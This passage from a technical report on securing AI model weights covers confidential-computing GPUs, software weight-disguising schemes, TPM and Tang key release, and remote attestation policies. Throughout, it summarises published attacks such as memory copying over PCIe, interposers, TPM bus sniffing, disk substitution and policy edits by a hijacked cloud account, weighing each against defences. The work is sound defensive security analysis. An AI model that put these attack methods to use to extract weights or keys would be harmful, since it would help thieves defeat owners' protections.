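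Jain and colleagues estimate a longer delay, roughly 10–20%, based on a 2024 study of Hopper's H100 and a 2025 study of both CPU and GPU TEEs. The hardware and workloads differ too much for a direct comparison with NVIDIA's test, and an independent test on Blackwell would be more useful than either figure. Even a 20% delay is small compared with the cost of training a model that someone then steals.

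None of these figures covers a restart. With a bounce buffer, the CPU has to encrypt the whole model again after decrypting it, which roughly doubles the AES work at start-up. NVIDIA's operations guide therefore recommends a recent version of the OpenSSL encryption library, which uses faster processor instructions and helps systems with bounce buffers most.

### Reading weights out of memory

Attacks on memory differ mainly in the access they need. The least demanding attacks need only a program running on shared hardware, or measurements such as timing and power use. Jain and colleagues review several that infer a model's size or architecture, some from delays on shared connections and others from the GPU's power consumption. These attacks generally recover much less than the weights. Other attacks read data that a GPU fails to clear between users, which can expose more. In one published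 case, an attacker could read other users' chatbot answers.

GPU makers limit some of these leaks by disabling measurement features in confidential mode. Timing and power use are harder to hide. Pattern Labs and Anthropic still list side channels among the risks to both CPU and GPU TEEs.

An attacker who controls another host connected to the GPU may be able to copy GPU memory while the model runs. Jain and colleagues reproduced an attack called TunnelS, which does this with an altered GPU driver on a host outside the model's own system. The attack uses spare capacity on the PCIe connection, so it doesn't interrupt the service. They could copy 48 GB in about 45 seconds. Putting the pieces back in order took about eight hours for an 11 GB portion of a Llama model. They assumed that the attacker knew the architecture and had one correct pair of input and output to test each attempt.

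This test used L40S GPUs, which NVIDIA does not list as supporting confidential computing. Hopper's and Blackwell's firewalls should block such reads if they work as NVIDIA describes. The result therefore shows how exposed an ordinary GPU is, but it is not evidence that anyone has broken a confidential one.

An attacker with physical access can install an *interposer*, a device that sits between two components and records the data passing between them. Jain and colleagues describe the Hermes attack, in which an interposer on an unencrypted PCIe connection recorded enough data to rebuild a neural network exactly. Their own test simulated the device in software and rebuilt only a small image classifier, so it is weak evidence of the effort needed for a very large model. If the connection were encrypted, the interposer would record ciphertext.

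Restarting a server can expose the weights if the link between its CPU and GPU is unencrypted. The weights normally cross this link only once, while the model loads, and then stay in GPU memory, so an attacker who fits an interposer to a running server is too late to capture them. But if the attacker can cause a power cut and the server receives the decryption key automatically when it restarts, it will send the entire model through the interposer within minutes.

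Attackers can also target the wiring between the CPU and its memory. A CPU encrypts this memory, but to save time and space it generally uses a method like XTS, in which the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that exploited weaknesses of this kind, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Battering RAM used a device costing about $50 on DDR4 memory. TEE.fail worked on the newer DDR5 with equipment costing under $1,000, and extracted keys from machines protected by Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, including keys for forging attestations. The attackers needed control of the host's software as well as physical access.

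Watching for repeated ciphertext is a poor way to steal the weights themselves. A 16-byte block holds eight 16-bit weights, which together have too many possible values for an attacker to recognise by comparison. Stolen keys are the greater danger, because a thief may be able to use them to get the data key.

In a *cold boot* attack, an attacker removes a computer's memory chips and reads them in another machine. This is possible because the chips keep their contents for a short time after the power goes off, and for longer when cold. The attack has worked against ordinary computers since 2008, but it would recover only encrypted data from a confidential VM's memory. GPU memory isn't encrypted, but its chips are bonded into the same package as the processor, so the attacker can't just move them to another machine. Jain and colleagues argue that someone who probed the hardware could still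 recover the weights, even from a confidential GPU, but they do not demonstrate it.

According to Thiergart and colleagues, commercial confidential computing does not promise to withstand physical attacks. Their draft would require tamper protection for the computing cores and the accelerator's memory, since both handle readable data. The chip would have to detect an attempt to open it and might respond by erasing its secrets. Such features take years to design, so they urge AI companies to negotiate with chip makers before the next designs are fixed. For now, locks, guards and cameras have to protect against the fifth attack situation, in which an attacker probes a running machine.

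### CloakLM and Amulet

Two research systems disguise the weights in software to try to make captured memory useless. They suit different machines and rely on different assumptions about the attacker.

CloakLM works with ordinary GPUs. The serving program normally stores a model's layers in order and in long continuous stretches of memory, which helps a thief reassemble them. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters them across GPU memory in 2 MB pages. It can also reshuffle the pages while the model runs, and it fills the PCIe connection with meaningless traffic to slow copying.

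For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the share of memory in continuous stretches fell from 91% to 2%. The TunnelS-based attack could no longer reassemble even 64 MB of weights in eight hours, and the extra traffic increased the time to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. Jain and colleagues measured no slowdown in normal operation, but loading took 9 seconds longer for an 8-billion-parameter model and 35.5 seconds longer for one with 30 billion. At that rate, a model with 1 trillion parameters would take roughly 19 minutes longer to load after every restart, unless it loaded over many connections in parallel.

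The security result depends heavily on the simulated thief's method, which was to try different page orders until the model gave the right answer. A 64 MB model fills 32 pages, which have about 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible orders, far too many to try. But each page still holds about a million readable weights. A better attacker might compare pages to work out which belong together or, if the owner fine-tuned the stolen model from a public one, match the pages against the public model. The paper didn't test either method.

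CloakLM also requires the host's operating system, hypervisor and drivers to be trustworthy, because software with that level of control can look up where each page went. It therefore does not protect against the hostile administrator in the fourth attack situation. Jain and colleagues fairly describe it as a complement to confidential computing that makes theft harder without guaranteeing secrecy, although they tested it only on GPUs without confidential computing. An owner who has to rent ordinary GPUs can add it with little overhead, but it is a poor substitute for hardware isolation.

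Amulet makes nearly the opposite assumption. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, designed it for laptops and phones whose owners may try to steal the model and control everything except a small TEE in the CPU. The TEE decrypts the weights, disguises them with random matrices and puts the disguised version in ordinary memory, where a normal GPU can use it. For a layer with weights W and input X, the calculation is:

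P(X − T)Q · Q⁻¹WS + PTWS = PXWS

P, Q and S are secret random matrices, and T is a random mask that changes with every request. The GPU receives the masked input P(X − T)Q, the masked weights Q⁻¹WS and a correction term, PTWS, which the TEE prepares in advance. When the GPU multiplies the input by the weights, Q and Q⁻¹ cancel, and adding the correction removes the effect of T. The result is PXWS, which is the correct answer XW still hidden between P and S. Each later layer's weights carry a mask that cancels the one left by the layer before, and the TEE removes the last masks after the final layer. Each request enters the TEE only twice, however many layers the model has.

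On a laptop with an Intel SGX enclave and a consumer GPU, Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as an unprotected model, but was still 8 to 9 times faster than running everything inside the TEE. The largest model tested was GPT-2 XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, less than 1% of the size of the model in NVIDIA's test. Disguising the weights also increased the size of ResNet-152, an image model, from 223 to 677 MB.

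Mao and colleagues offer a proof that the masked weights reveal no information about the originals. The proof assumes that the secret matrices are drawn uniformly from all invertible ones, but no such uniform distribution exists for real numbers, so the program has to draw the entries from a limited range. Doubling all the weights in a layer would then double the typical size of the masked ones, so the masked weights reveal at least the overall scale of the originals. This leak is probably harmless on its own, but it makes the guarantee weaker than the proof suggests. Researchers have broken several earlier schemes that disguised weights in similar ways. Mao and colleagues also leave side-channel attacks on the TEE to other defences.

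In a data centre, a confidential GPU is the better choice because it loses only a few per cent of performance, while Amulet runs about three to five times slower. Amulet makes more sense on a device whose accelerator has no TEE, where it could replace the unencrypted bridge between CPU and GPU. The device still needs a key to decrypt the model the first time, and the TEE has to keep the masks secret afterwards. If a power cut erases the masks, the disguised weights become useless, and the TEE has to obtain the data key and prepare the model again.

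## Automatic release by the machine or its local network

A restarted server can get its key automatically, either from its own TPM or from another machine on the same network. Both methods come from ordinary disk encryption. A disk encrypted with LUKS, the standard format on Linux, normally needs a passphrase at start-up. Red Hat's *NBDE (Network-Bound Disk Encryption) Technology* calls this "a no-go for data centers", because somebody would have to type the passphrase into every machine. A company can use the same methods to release either a disk key or the wrapping key for a model file.

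### How a TPM records the boot

A TPM has a set of *registers* (platform configuration registers, or PCRs), each holding one hash. Most go back to zero when the machine restarts. Software can't write a chosen value into a register. It can only *extend* the register, which mixes a new measurement into the old value:

new register = hash(old register ‖ measurement)

The sign ‖ joins the two values. The measurement is usually the hash of the software about to run. Suppose the firmware records a boot loader with hash L and then a driver with hash D in the same register. The final value is hash(hash(0 ‖ L) ‖ D), which anyone who knows L and D can calculate in advance. If an attacker has altered the boot loader, the register already holds a different value before the altered code starts. The attacker would have to find a measurement that returns the register to the expected value, and nobody knows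 how to do that for SHA-256, the usual hash.

Different registers cover different parts of the start-up. The table combines the manual for GRUB, a common Linux boot loader, with a list from Silvenga's *LUKS TPM Unlock*. Silvenga copied that list from the manual for systemd, which manages start-up on most Linux systems.

| Register | What it records | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Main firmware code | A firmware update |
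| 4 | Boot loader | A boot loader update |
| 7 | Secure Boot settings | Turning Secure Boot off, or changing the keys it trusts |
| 8 | GRUB's commands and the kernel's start-up options | Different options |
| 9 | Files that GRUB reads, including the kernel, and the early-boot file system | A kernel update |
| 11 | Kernel image and stages of start-up, on systems with systemd's boot tools | A kernel update, or reaching the next stage |
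| 15 | Identity of the unlocked disk, if this option is on | Unlocking a different disk |

Secure Boot, in register 7, is a firmware feature that, unlike measured boot, blocks software not signed with a trusted key.

### Sealing a key to the registers

A LUKS disk has a *volume key*, which encrypts the data. As Trail of Bits' *Vulnerabilities in LUKS2 disk encryption for confidential VMs* (2025) explains, the disk's header has several slots, each with a copy of the volume key encrypted under a different password or token. One slot can therefore be for the TPM and another for a passphrase. Sealing takes four steps:

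1. At setup, a program generates a random secret that opens the TPM's slot, and chooses the registers that have to match.
2. The TPM encrypts the secret under a key that never leaves the chip and ties it to the chosen register values. The program saves the result, the *sealed key*, on the disk.
3. At the next restart, each stage of the boot extends the registers before starting the next stage.
4. An early-boot program sends the sealed key to the TPM. If the registers match, the TPM returns the secret, and the program unlocks the disk.

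One TPM can't open keys sealed by another, so a company that runs a model on 500 servers needs 500 sealed copies of the model's key. No central service can withdraw those copies, and a thief can pick whichever server is easiest to reach.

Even a policy that checks no registers stops a thief who has only the disk or a snapshot of it, according to *Setting up LUKS disk encryption*, a guide for Flatcar, a version of Linux for servers. To protect against altered boot software, the policy must cover every piece of software that could misuse the key. Security Innovation, a security company, set up an Ubuntu machine whose policy covered the firmware, boot loader, Secure Boot and kernel, and said many online guides recommend a similar policy. The policy left out the early-boot file system, which contains the script that unlocks the disk, so an attacker could get the key in a few minutes by changing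 that script.

Start-up options can cause the same problem. A post to an openSUSE mailing list, *Auto-unlock of encrypted root using TPM in grub2 allows trivial access*, described a setup in which GRUB's settings file was on the encrypted disk. GRUB read the kernel's options only after unlocking the disk, so the policy couldn't check them, and an attacker could add an option that opened an administrator's command line. According to its manual, GRUB now requires the disk password before anyone can use its command line or edit a menu entry.

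### Updates and signed policies

Checking more registers makes the policy stricter, but also makes it more likely that a routine update will block the next restart. For example, installing a new kernel changes the value that GRUB will produce in register 9. If the policy includes that register, the TPM will not release the secret, and the server will wait for a passphrase. A company that updates all its servers overnight could have to enter a passphrase for every one of them.

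Flatcar's guide gives two ways around this. An operator can turn off automatic updates, which leaves known flaws in place. Alternatively, a script can remove the register checks before each update and restore them two restarts later, but until then the TPM will return the secret to any software on that machine.

It is better to calculate the new register values before restarting. The TPM's event log lists the measurements behind each value, so a program can replace the old kernel's hash with the new one and repeat the calculation. The values after a firmware update are harder to predict, because the order of the drivers may change along with the code. GRUB's manual recommends restarting after a firmware update to read the new values, and then sealing or signing again.

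A *signed policy* avoids resealing the key. At setup, the TPM ties the secret to the owner's public signing key instead of fixed register values. The rule is roughly "return the secret if the owner has signed the current values". Before each update, the owner calculates the new values, signs them and puts the signature on the boot partition. The owner can also sign values for several kernels, so a server can go back to an older one if an update fails.

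Signed policies allow a rollback attack, which *Dropping pcr-oracle in user space Full Disk Encryption* (Planas, 2026) gives as one reason for openSUSE to abandon them. An attacker copies the kernel, early-boot files and signature from the unencrypted boot partition, waits until somebody publishes a flaw in that version, and puts the old files back with their still-valid signature. OpenSUSE's replacement stores the current policy in the TPM's permanent memory and overwrites it at each update, so the old values no longer match. This requires a TPM function introduced in a 2016 revision of the specification.

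The security of signed policies also depends on where the signing key is stored. The openSUSE tool could keep the key on the server's own encrypted disk, where an intruder who took over the running server could use it to approve altered boot software. An AI company would do better to sign policies on a separate machine, preferably with an HSM, because one signature may be valid for thousands of servers.

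### Releasing a key over the network with Tang

Tang is a small server program that helps machines with encrypted disks recover their keys, and Clevis is the matching program on those machines. Red Hat calls this network-bound disk encryption. *Introduction to Tang and Clevis* (Tweedale, 2016) reports that the server in Tang's predecessor, Deo, decrypted each key and sent it back, which exposed every key to the server. Tang avoids this by using the McCallum-Relyea exchange.

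The exchange uses points on an elliptic curve, with a public starting point G. Multiplying G by a secret number is easy, but today's computers can't feasibly work out the number from the result. The Tang server has a secret number s and publishes S = sG.

At setup, the client:

1. picks a random number c and calculates C = cG;
2. calculates K = cS and uses K to encrypt the secret that unlocks the disk;
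3. keeps C and S, and erases c and K.

At each restart, the client:

1. picks a new random number e and sends X = C + eG to the server;
2. receives Y = sX;
3. calculates K = Y − eS.

The last step gives the right key because Y = sC + seG and eS = seG, so subtracting eS from Y leaves sC. This equals the original key, cS, because both are scG. An example with ordinary numbers shows the arithmetic, though not the security. With G = 1, s = 5 and c = 3, the client stores C = 3 and S = 5 and encrypts with K = 15. At restart, the client picks e = 4 and sends X = 7. The server returns Y = 35, and the client calculates 35 − 4 × 5 = 15.

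The server never learns K, because it sees only X. Since e is random and new each time, X is equally likely to be any point on the curve, whatever C is. Someone listening on the network sees X and Y but can't subtract eS from Y to get K without knowing e, so the messages don't need their own encryption. Latchset's project page, *Tang*, explains that if the client left out e and sent C, the server would return K, and any listener could read it.

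Tang doesn't check who is asking or what software they are running. Red Hat's *Network-Bound Disk Encryption (NBDE)* warns that any machine that can reach the Tang server can decrypt any disk bound to it. If an intruder copies a server's disk and takes over an office printer that can reach Tang, they can use the printer to recover the key. The firewall rules around the Tang server are effectively its release policy, and Red Hat recommends blocking guest networks and separating production from development.

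Clevis also has to get the right S at setup. According to the Clevis manual, it shows a fingerprint of the server's signing keys and prompts the administrator to trust or reject them. If the administrator accepts a fake server's keys without comparing the fingerprint with a trusted copy, whoever runs that server can later decrypt the disk. Automated setup scripts should include the expected fingerprint.

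A server that can't reach Tang keeps trying and does not start. Most operators therefore run several Tang servers, any one of which is enough. The Tang manual recommends giving each its own keys, because sharing them increases the risk of a leak. Red Hat advises against running Tang on the cluster it unlocks, which could leave Tang and the cluster each waiting for the other after a power cut.

Unlike a TPM, Tang lets the owner stop a stolen machine from recovering its key K. The owner creates a new server key, binds the remaining machines to it and deletes the old private key s. The stolen disk still contains C, but nobody can calculate K from it without s. This fails if the thief obtained s before it was deleted, because he can then calculate K = sC with a single multiplication, without the server. Latchset protects s with ordinary file permissions by default and mentions an HSM as an alternative.

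Tang is also a weak choice for weights that must stay secret for decades. A sufficiently large quantum computer could compute s from S, and the stolen disk contains both S and C. Unlike the attack on key messages described earlier, this attack would not require recorded network traffic.

### Listening to the TPM's wires

A TPM that is a separate chip returns the secret to the processor over a set of wires called a *bus*, and may send it unencrypted. Wetzels (2022), in *TPM Sniffing Attacks Against Non-Bitlocker Targets*, compared BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows, with five Linux tools, including those from Clevis and systemd. None of them encrypted the traffic in practice, and only one, Safeboot, required a PIN by default. Wetzels also published software that extracts the key from signals recorded by a commercial logic analyser.

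The attacker has to open the machine, and the difficulty of attaching a probe depends on the motherboard. On some boards, a clip fits onto an accessible chip on the same bus. On others, the wires are under a fan or on the back of the board, and the attacker needs fine probes or soldering. Wetzels suggests practising on a machine of the same model first, because time is usually short. As with the interposer described earlier, an attacker in a data centre could fit the probe and then force a restart.

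One defence is to encrypt the session between the TPM and the processor. *Protecting against rogue devices in openSUSE with Full Disk Encryption* (Planas, 2025) reports that systemd adopted encrypted sessions early, though Wetzels had not found them in use in 2022. To Planas's knowledge, Clevis was still exposed. Encryption stops an attacker who only listens to the traffic, but a processor with no stored secret has trouble telling the real TPM from a device imitating it. *TPM is not the holy way* (Forgette, 2022) describes an active attack on separate TPM chips that also gets past encrypted sessions. Wetzels recommends using a TPM that runs inside the processor where possible, since it has no exposed bus. Also requiring a PIN, discussed later with other forms of human approval, stops the TPM from releasing the secret unattended.

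### Substituting the disk

oddlama (2025), in *Bypassing disk encryption on systems with automatic TPM2 unlock*, demonstrated an attack that needs no probes. With preparation, about ten minutes of physical access is enough. The article demonstrates it on two real systems, Fedora with Clevis and NixOS with systemd's tool.

The attack works because the early-boot program finds its disk by an identifier that isn't secret. If an attacker substitutes another encrypted disk with the same identifier, the approved firmware, kernel and early-boot software still start normally. The registers have the expected values because they have recorded the software but not the disk. Programs on the substitute disk can then request the original disk's key from the TPM.

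The remedy is to measure the disk too. After unlocking a disk, systemd can extend register 15 with a value derived from the disk's volume key, which the attacker doesn't know and so can't copy to the substitute disk. If the policy requires register 15 to be zero, the TPM won't release the secret again after any disk has been unlocked this way. According to the security company Neodyme, BitLocker has a similar safeguard, in which Microsoft's boot loader uses register 11 to stop later programs from unsealing the key.

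OpenSUSE uses the measurement differently, because its update tool must still be able to use the TPM's policy after start-up. Planas describes a service that compares register 15 with the expected value just before the main system starts, and stops the machine if they differ. The register's value depends on the order of measurements, so three encrypted disks could produce six different values. OpenSUSE therefore always unlocks them in the same order.

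Developers have disagreed about how serious this attack is. In *Potential LUKS encryption bypass through filesystem confusion*, a forum discussion about the server system IncusOS, a developer first argued that the attack was "moot" there because every program came from a verified read-only partition. The team later found that IncusOS was vulnerable, published a high-severity warning and tightened the policy. *Is tpm2-measure-pcr really an additional security?* (Patatetom, 2025) quotes a message from Lennart Poettering, a systemd developer, saying that register 15 was never really meant for disk encryption and that the design assumes a single encrypted file system.

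*Full disk encryption bypass on systems using TPM* (errorteapot, 2026) asked the Fedora project in May 2026 to turn on the measurement by default, because a user can include register 15 in a policy without any warning that nothing is being recorded in it. Fedora replied that systemd should fix the problem and that Fedora's default uses shouldn't be vulnerable in practice. An operator should therefore test a spare server with a substitute disk instead of assuming that a current version of Linux is safe.

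### Bugs in approved software

Other attacks exploit flaws in approved software. Pulse Security's *Mashing Enter to bypass full disk encryption with TPM* shows how the company's testers used a keyboard to get an administrator's command line during the early-boot stage of a Linux system with Clevis. This took a minute or two, and they could then use the TPM to unlock the disk. The TPM's registers all held the correct values because the testers had not changed any software.

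In May 2026, a researcher released YellowKey, an exploit for a similar flaw in Windows that uses the Windows recovery system to open disks protected by BitLocker. It needs physical access and takes seconds, according to Ars Technica's *Zero-day exploit completely defeats default Windows 11 BitLocker protections* (2026). The flaw also affects Windows Server 2022 and 2025, and the WSGR Data Advisor (2026) described it in June as widely unpatched. Intertec Systems' *CVE-2026-45585 YellowKey Unpatched Windows 11 BitLocker Bypass via WinRE* reports that adding a PIN blocks the published exploit, although the researcher claims to have an unreleased version that bypasses the PIN.

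YellowKey itself doesn't affect Linux servers, but no choice of registers would prevent this kind of attack, because register values can show that software is approved but not that it is free of undiscovered bugs. Once a bug is known, the owner has to install the fix and make sure the TPM no longer accepts the old version.

### Results in the eight attack situations

Clevis can require both the TPM and a Tang server to release the key. It uses *Shamir's secret sharing*, which splits a secret into shares so that a chosen number of them, the threshold, can rebuild it and any smaller number reveals nothing. One share goes to the TPM and the other to Tang, with a threshold of two. If an administrator sets the threshold to one by mistake, either method releases the key on its own, and an attacker only has to defeat the weaker one.

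The table assumes that the owner has set up each method correctly and closed the published gaps.

| Attack situation | TPM alone | Tang alone | TPM and Tang |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Copied or stolen storage | Protects | Protects if the thief can't reach the Tang server | Protects |
| 2. Theft of the whole machine while off | Weak, because the machine unlocks itself anywhere | Protects if the thief can't reach the Tang server | Protects if the thief can't reach the Tang server |
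| 3. Altered boot software | Protects if the policy covers the altered part | No protection | Protects if the policy covers the altered part |
| 4. Hostile host administrator | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| 5. Physical attack on a running machine | No protection, and a restart may expose the key on the bus | No protection | No protection for weights in memory, but the bus exposes only one share |
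| 6. Compromised key-service administrator | No key service to attack, but whoever holds a policy-signing key can approve altered software | Fails if the attacker also has a copy of the disk | Protects unless the attacker also gets the TPM to release its share |
| 7. Compromise of the approved program while it runs | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| 8. Approved machine started for an unapproved purpose | No protection | No protection, though logs may reveal it | No protection, though logs may reveal it |

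Flatcar rates Tang as slightly weaker than a TPM, while Red Hat credits only Tang with protecting against the theft of a whole server. Both assessments are right, but for different kinds of theft. Someone who copies a disk and has access to the company's network can use Tang to unlock the copy, but can't use the original machine's TPM. Burglars who take the whole server have its TPM but can't reach Tang, unless the server can connect to the network remotely. *TPM sniffing* describes testers who used secrets from an unlocked disk to connect to a company's private network. A stolen AI server with similar credentials might reach Tang the same way, so firewalls should also block Tang requests that arrive through remote-access connections.

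In the fourth situation, the hostile administrator can read the released key from ordinary memory. If the model runs in a virtual machine with a software TPM provided by the host, the administrator may control the TPM as well. Stopping the administrator requires a TEE and a key service that checks the TEE remotely before releasing the key.

Requiring both methods helps most in the sixth situation. A Tang administrator who copies s and obtains a disk can calculate only Tang's share of the secret. The other share is still sealed in the original server's TPM. Requiring both also reduces availability, because a failed TPM or an unreachable Tang server will stop the restart.

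When the employee starts a spare server at night, both methods release the key because the machine, software and network are all the expected ones. Red Hat recommends collecting Tang's logs centrally to spot requests outside planned maintenance. The server may be running the model before anyone reads the log, so someone would have to be watching to stop the employee in time. The log can show the time and network address of the request but not which model the employee unlocked, because the random number e hides which disk the request is for.

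## Automatic release after a remote check of the machine

A Tang server answers any machine that can reach it, and a TPM will unlock a stolen server anywhere. With *remote attestation*, a separate key service checks signed evidence about the requesting machine's hardware and software before releasing the data key.

NVIDIA's 2026 reference architecture applies the method to a model that a company runs on its own servers but does not own. The model's owner wants to keep the weights secret from the company's administrators.

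### One release, step by step

In preparation, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the owner builds and signs an image of the confidential VM, encrypts the weights, and uploads the key to the key service with a release policy. The company turns on the GPUs' confidential mode and starts the VM from the owner's image. A release then takes seven steps:

1. The *verifier*, the part of the key service that checks evidence, sends the VM a nonce. This nonce is a random challenge for a single request and has nothing to do with the AES-GCM nonces described earlier.
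2. A program in the VM generates a new public and private key. The private key stays in the VM's encrypted memory.
3. The program collects signed evidence from the CPU and the GPUs. The evidence covers firmware versions, security settings and the hash of the VM's image, and it includes the nonce and the public key.
4. The verifier checks the signatures and compares the hashes and settings with *reference values*, meaning the values the owner has approved.
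5. The *key broker*, another part of the key service, confirms the requester's identity and the verifier's result.
6. If the release policy allows it, the key service unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the VM's public key and sends it.
7. The VM decrypts the data key, uses it to decrypt the weights in protected memory, and begins to accept requests.

NVIDIA specifies only "a secure channel" for delivering the key. The steps that involve the VM's public key follow Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design.

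NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a version for Kubernetes, software that distributes programs across many servers. The verifier can pass the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's online checking service, and a VM that passes receives a token, which it exchanges for the key. The owner then doesn't have to keep track of every GPU firmware version, but a restart may depend on an outside company's service being reachable.

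### What the nonce, public key and GPU evidence prevent

Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, built a system that ties these values together. It protects an adapter, a small set of private weights that specialises a public language model. For each request, the VM computes:

D = SHA-512(protocol, nonce, public key, session, role, program name, hash of the boot log)

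The CPU signs D together with its measurements of the VM. The verifier has the nonce it sent and the connection's public key, so it can compute D itself and reject evidence that doesn't match. In tests on real hardware, the system did not release secrets to VMs with altered programs or start-up options, even when an altered program still reported its old name.

Leaving the VM's public key out of the evidence would be the worst mistake. The host relays every message between the VM and the key service, so a hostile administrator could forward the VM's genuine evidence with their own public key attached. The service would then encrypt the data key for the administrator, who could read it without breaking any hardware.

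The nonce prevents an attacker from reusing old evidence. If that evidence contains a public key, replaying it is useless without the matching private key, which normally disappears when the VM stops. But without a nonce, an attacker who had stolen the private key through a software bug could keep sending that VM's old evidence and collect every new data key that the policy covers, even with no approved machine running.

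Without GPU evidence, the key service can verify that the VM is genuine but not where the weights will go next, so a hostile host could attach a GPU with its confidential mode off. The approved program can also check the GPU evidence itself. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes a design by the company Tinfoil in which a measured start-up program fetches the GPUs' evidence and adds the results to the CPU's report.

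The CPU and GPU each sign their own evidence. Intel's documentation for its checking service describes the two sets of evidence as independent, so a pair of valid signatures does not prove that this GPU is connected to this CPU. Confirming the connection depends on trustworthy software in the VM, and an attacker who can forge the CPU's evidence can pair it with evidence from a GPU in another computer.

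Attestation evidence is also better at showing what software is running than where it is running. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which adds attestation to the protocol behind secure web connections. The team tested seven ways of tying evidence to a connection, and none stopped an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine. Li and colleagues also use attested TLS and argue that their version blocks such diversions, but they assume that the TEE hardware is sound. It is unclear how far the Sardar team's finding applies to a service that encrypts the data key directly with a public key from the evidence.

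### An example release policy

A policy for a model on servers with eight GPUs could look like this:

```
When a machine requests the data key for model M, version V:

  require: V is the current version of M
  require: all signatures lead to the chip makers' root keys
  require: all certificates are still valid
  require: CPU and GPU evidence contain this request's nonce
  require: CPU evidence contains the requester's public key

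  require: the CPU is on the owner's list of machines
  require: CPU firmware version >= minimum version
  require: debug mode is off
  require: the image hash is on the approved list for M
  require: 8 GPUs, all with approved firmware and
           confidential mode on

  If every requirement holds:
      unwrap the data key
      encrypt it with the requester's public key
      send it
      log the time, machine, image and model
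  Otherwise:
      send nothing and log the reason
```

Pattern Labs and Anthropic expect that one program will usually load many different models, so the program's hash alone doesn't show which model the machine is about to run. The approved list is therefore specific to model M.

The minimum firmware version is the requirement most likely to cause trouble. Li and colleagues wanted to accept only platforms that Intel rated as up to date, but their cloud provider's machine reported an out-of-date status, so they had to relax the policy to run their main experiments. An operator whose servers all fail this check after a power cut will be tempted to do the same, and should give any exception an expiry date.

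The image hash protects only what it covers. Gloria Z cites a Trail of Bits audit that found vulnerabilities caused by incomplete measurements in WhatsApp's private AI system. Start-up arguments and environment variables can change what a program does without changing its code. For example, if an unmeasured setting could make the loading program write its memory to disk after a crash, a hostile host could turn that setting on, crash the program and read the weights. The owner should put such settings in the measured image or make the program ignore them.

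### Cloud key services and other places for the keys

Some cloud providers offer a key service that can check attestation. In Amazon's service, the owner adds a condition to the wrapping key's policy that allows decryption only for a TEE with a particular measurement. This takes much less work than building a service to check attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn that a self-built service may validate evidence incorrectly, which would let an attacker substitute a malicious program and still pass the check.

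NVIDIA's design has more parts, partly because it divides responsibilities among different parties. In *Trust & Threat Model*, the model's owner writes the policy, a key-release authority holds the reference values and runs the key service, and the company's administrators run the machines without access to the key. By contrast, with a cloud key service, one administrator account may control the storage, the servers and the key policy. The cloud evidence that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe covers the program, operating system and boot process but not a GPU, so the approved program would have to check the GPU.

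Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the key service.

| Place | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's key service, in the owner's account | Easiest to set up, and may support attestation conditions | The provider, or anyone who takes over the account, may be able to decrypt the weights |
| The owner's own machine, elsewhere | An intruder in the cloud account can't edit the policy | The owner must build secure key storage and a correct verifier, and protect an outside network connection |
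| Inside the TEE that runs the model | The wrapping key never leaves the TEE | Hard to build, and some TEEs can't store a key permanently |

Their example of a stolen administrator account, the sixth attack situation, shows the danger of the cloud option. At first, the key policy has one rule:

```
allow decryption if the image hash is approved
```

After taking over the account, the attacker adds a second rule:

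```
allow decryption if the image hash is approved
allow decryption if the caller is the attacker
```

The attacker sends the wrapped data key to the service and gets back the unwrapped key, which can decrypt the weights on any computer. The wrapping key never leaves its HSM, nobody forges any evidence, and the model's servers keep running normally.

An alert for every policy change is useful but may come too late. Downloading a 2 TB model at 10 gigabits per second takes about 27 minutes, but an attacker can download the encrypted weights before changing the policy, and unwrapping the key then takes less than a second. Anyone who can edit the policy can in effect decrypt the weights, so the owner should guard the right to edit it as closely as the key. The account with that right should have no access to the stored weights, and the owner can require a second person to approve each change.

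Moving the key service to the owner's own machine forces an attacker to break into two separate systems, one for the weights and one for the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic go too far when they write that this "eliminates the risk of policy edits by a threat actor", because the owner's machine also has administrators, who could be compromised. NVIDIA lists a compromised key-release administrator among the attacks its design does not stop.

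NVIDIA's flow puts the key service "on-prem", which can mean in the same building as the servers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that whoever hosts a service protected only by software rules can bypass those rules. This weakness applies if the company that runs the servers also controls the key service. An HSM prevents the host from copying the wrapping key, but not from using it if the host can change the policy.

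Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's recommendations for SL4 and SL5 as effectively requiring the key service inside the TEE. This removes the outside administrator but places the wrapping key next to the program that handles users' prompts. An attacker who takes over that program might then get the key to every model the service protects, as well as the weights already in memory.

### When the approved image is unsafe

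As with a TPM's registers, a matching hash doesn't show that the approved software is safe.

Reviewers read the source code, but the hash is computed from the finished image. An attacker who controls the build server can add code that leaks the weights, and the owner will unknowingly approve the altered image. The owner can guard against this with a *reproducible build*, which produces exactly the same image from the same source every time. Two people build the image on separate machines and approve it only if the hashes match. Every stage has to be reproducible, from compiling the program to packaging it for the TEE.

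Gloria Z notes that full reproducibility is still uncommon. Many projects instead use a trusted build service such as GitHub Actions, which signs a record of what it built, but the owner then has to trust that service. Reproducible builds also fail to reveal tampering if both builders use the same malicious compiler. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention a 2016 demonstration that downloaded TEE build tools over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker could have replaced them. Builders should therefore check the hash of every tool they download.

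Developers use debug mode to look inside a TEE while their program runs, but a hostile host can use it to read the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that if the policy allows a TEE in debug mode to decrypt the weights, an attacker can probably decrypt them outside a TEE too. The policy should reject evidence that shows debug mode is on. Developers who need to debug can use a public model with a separate key.

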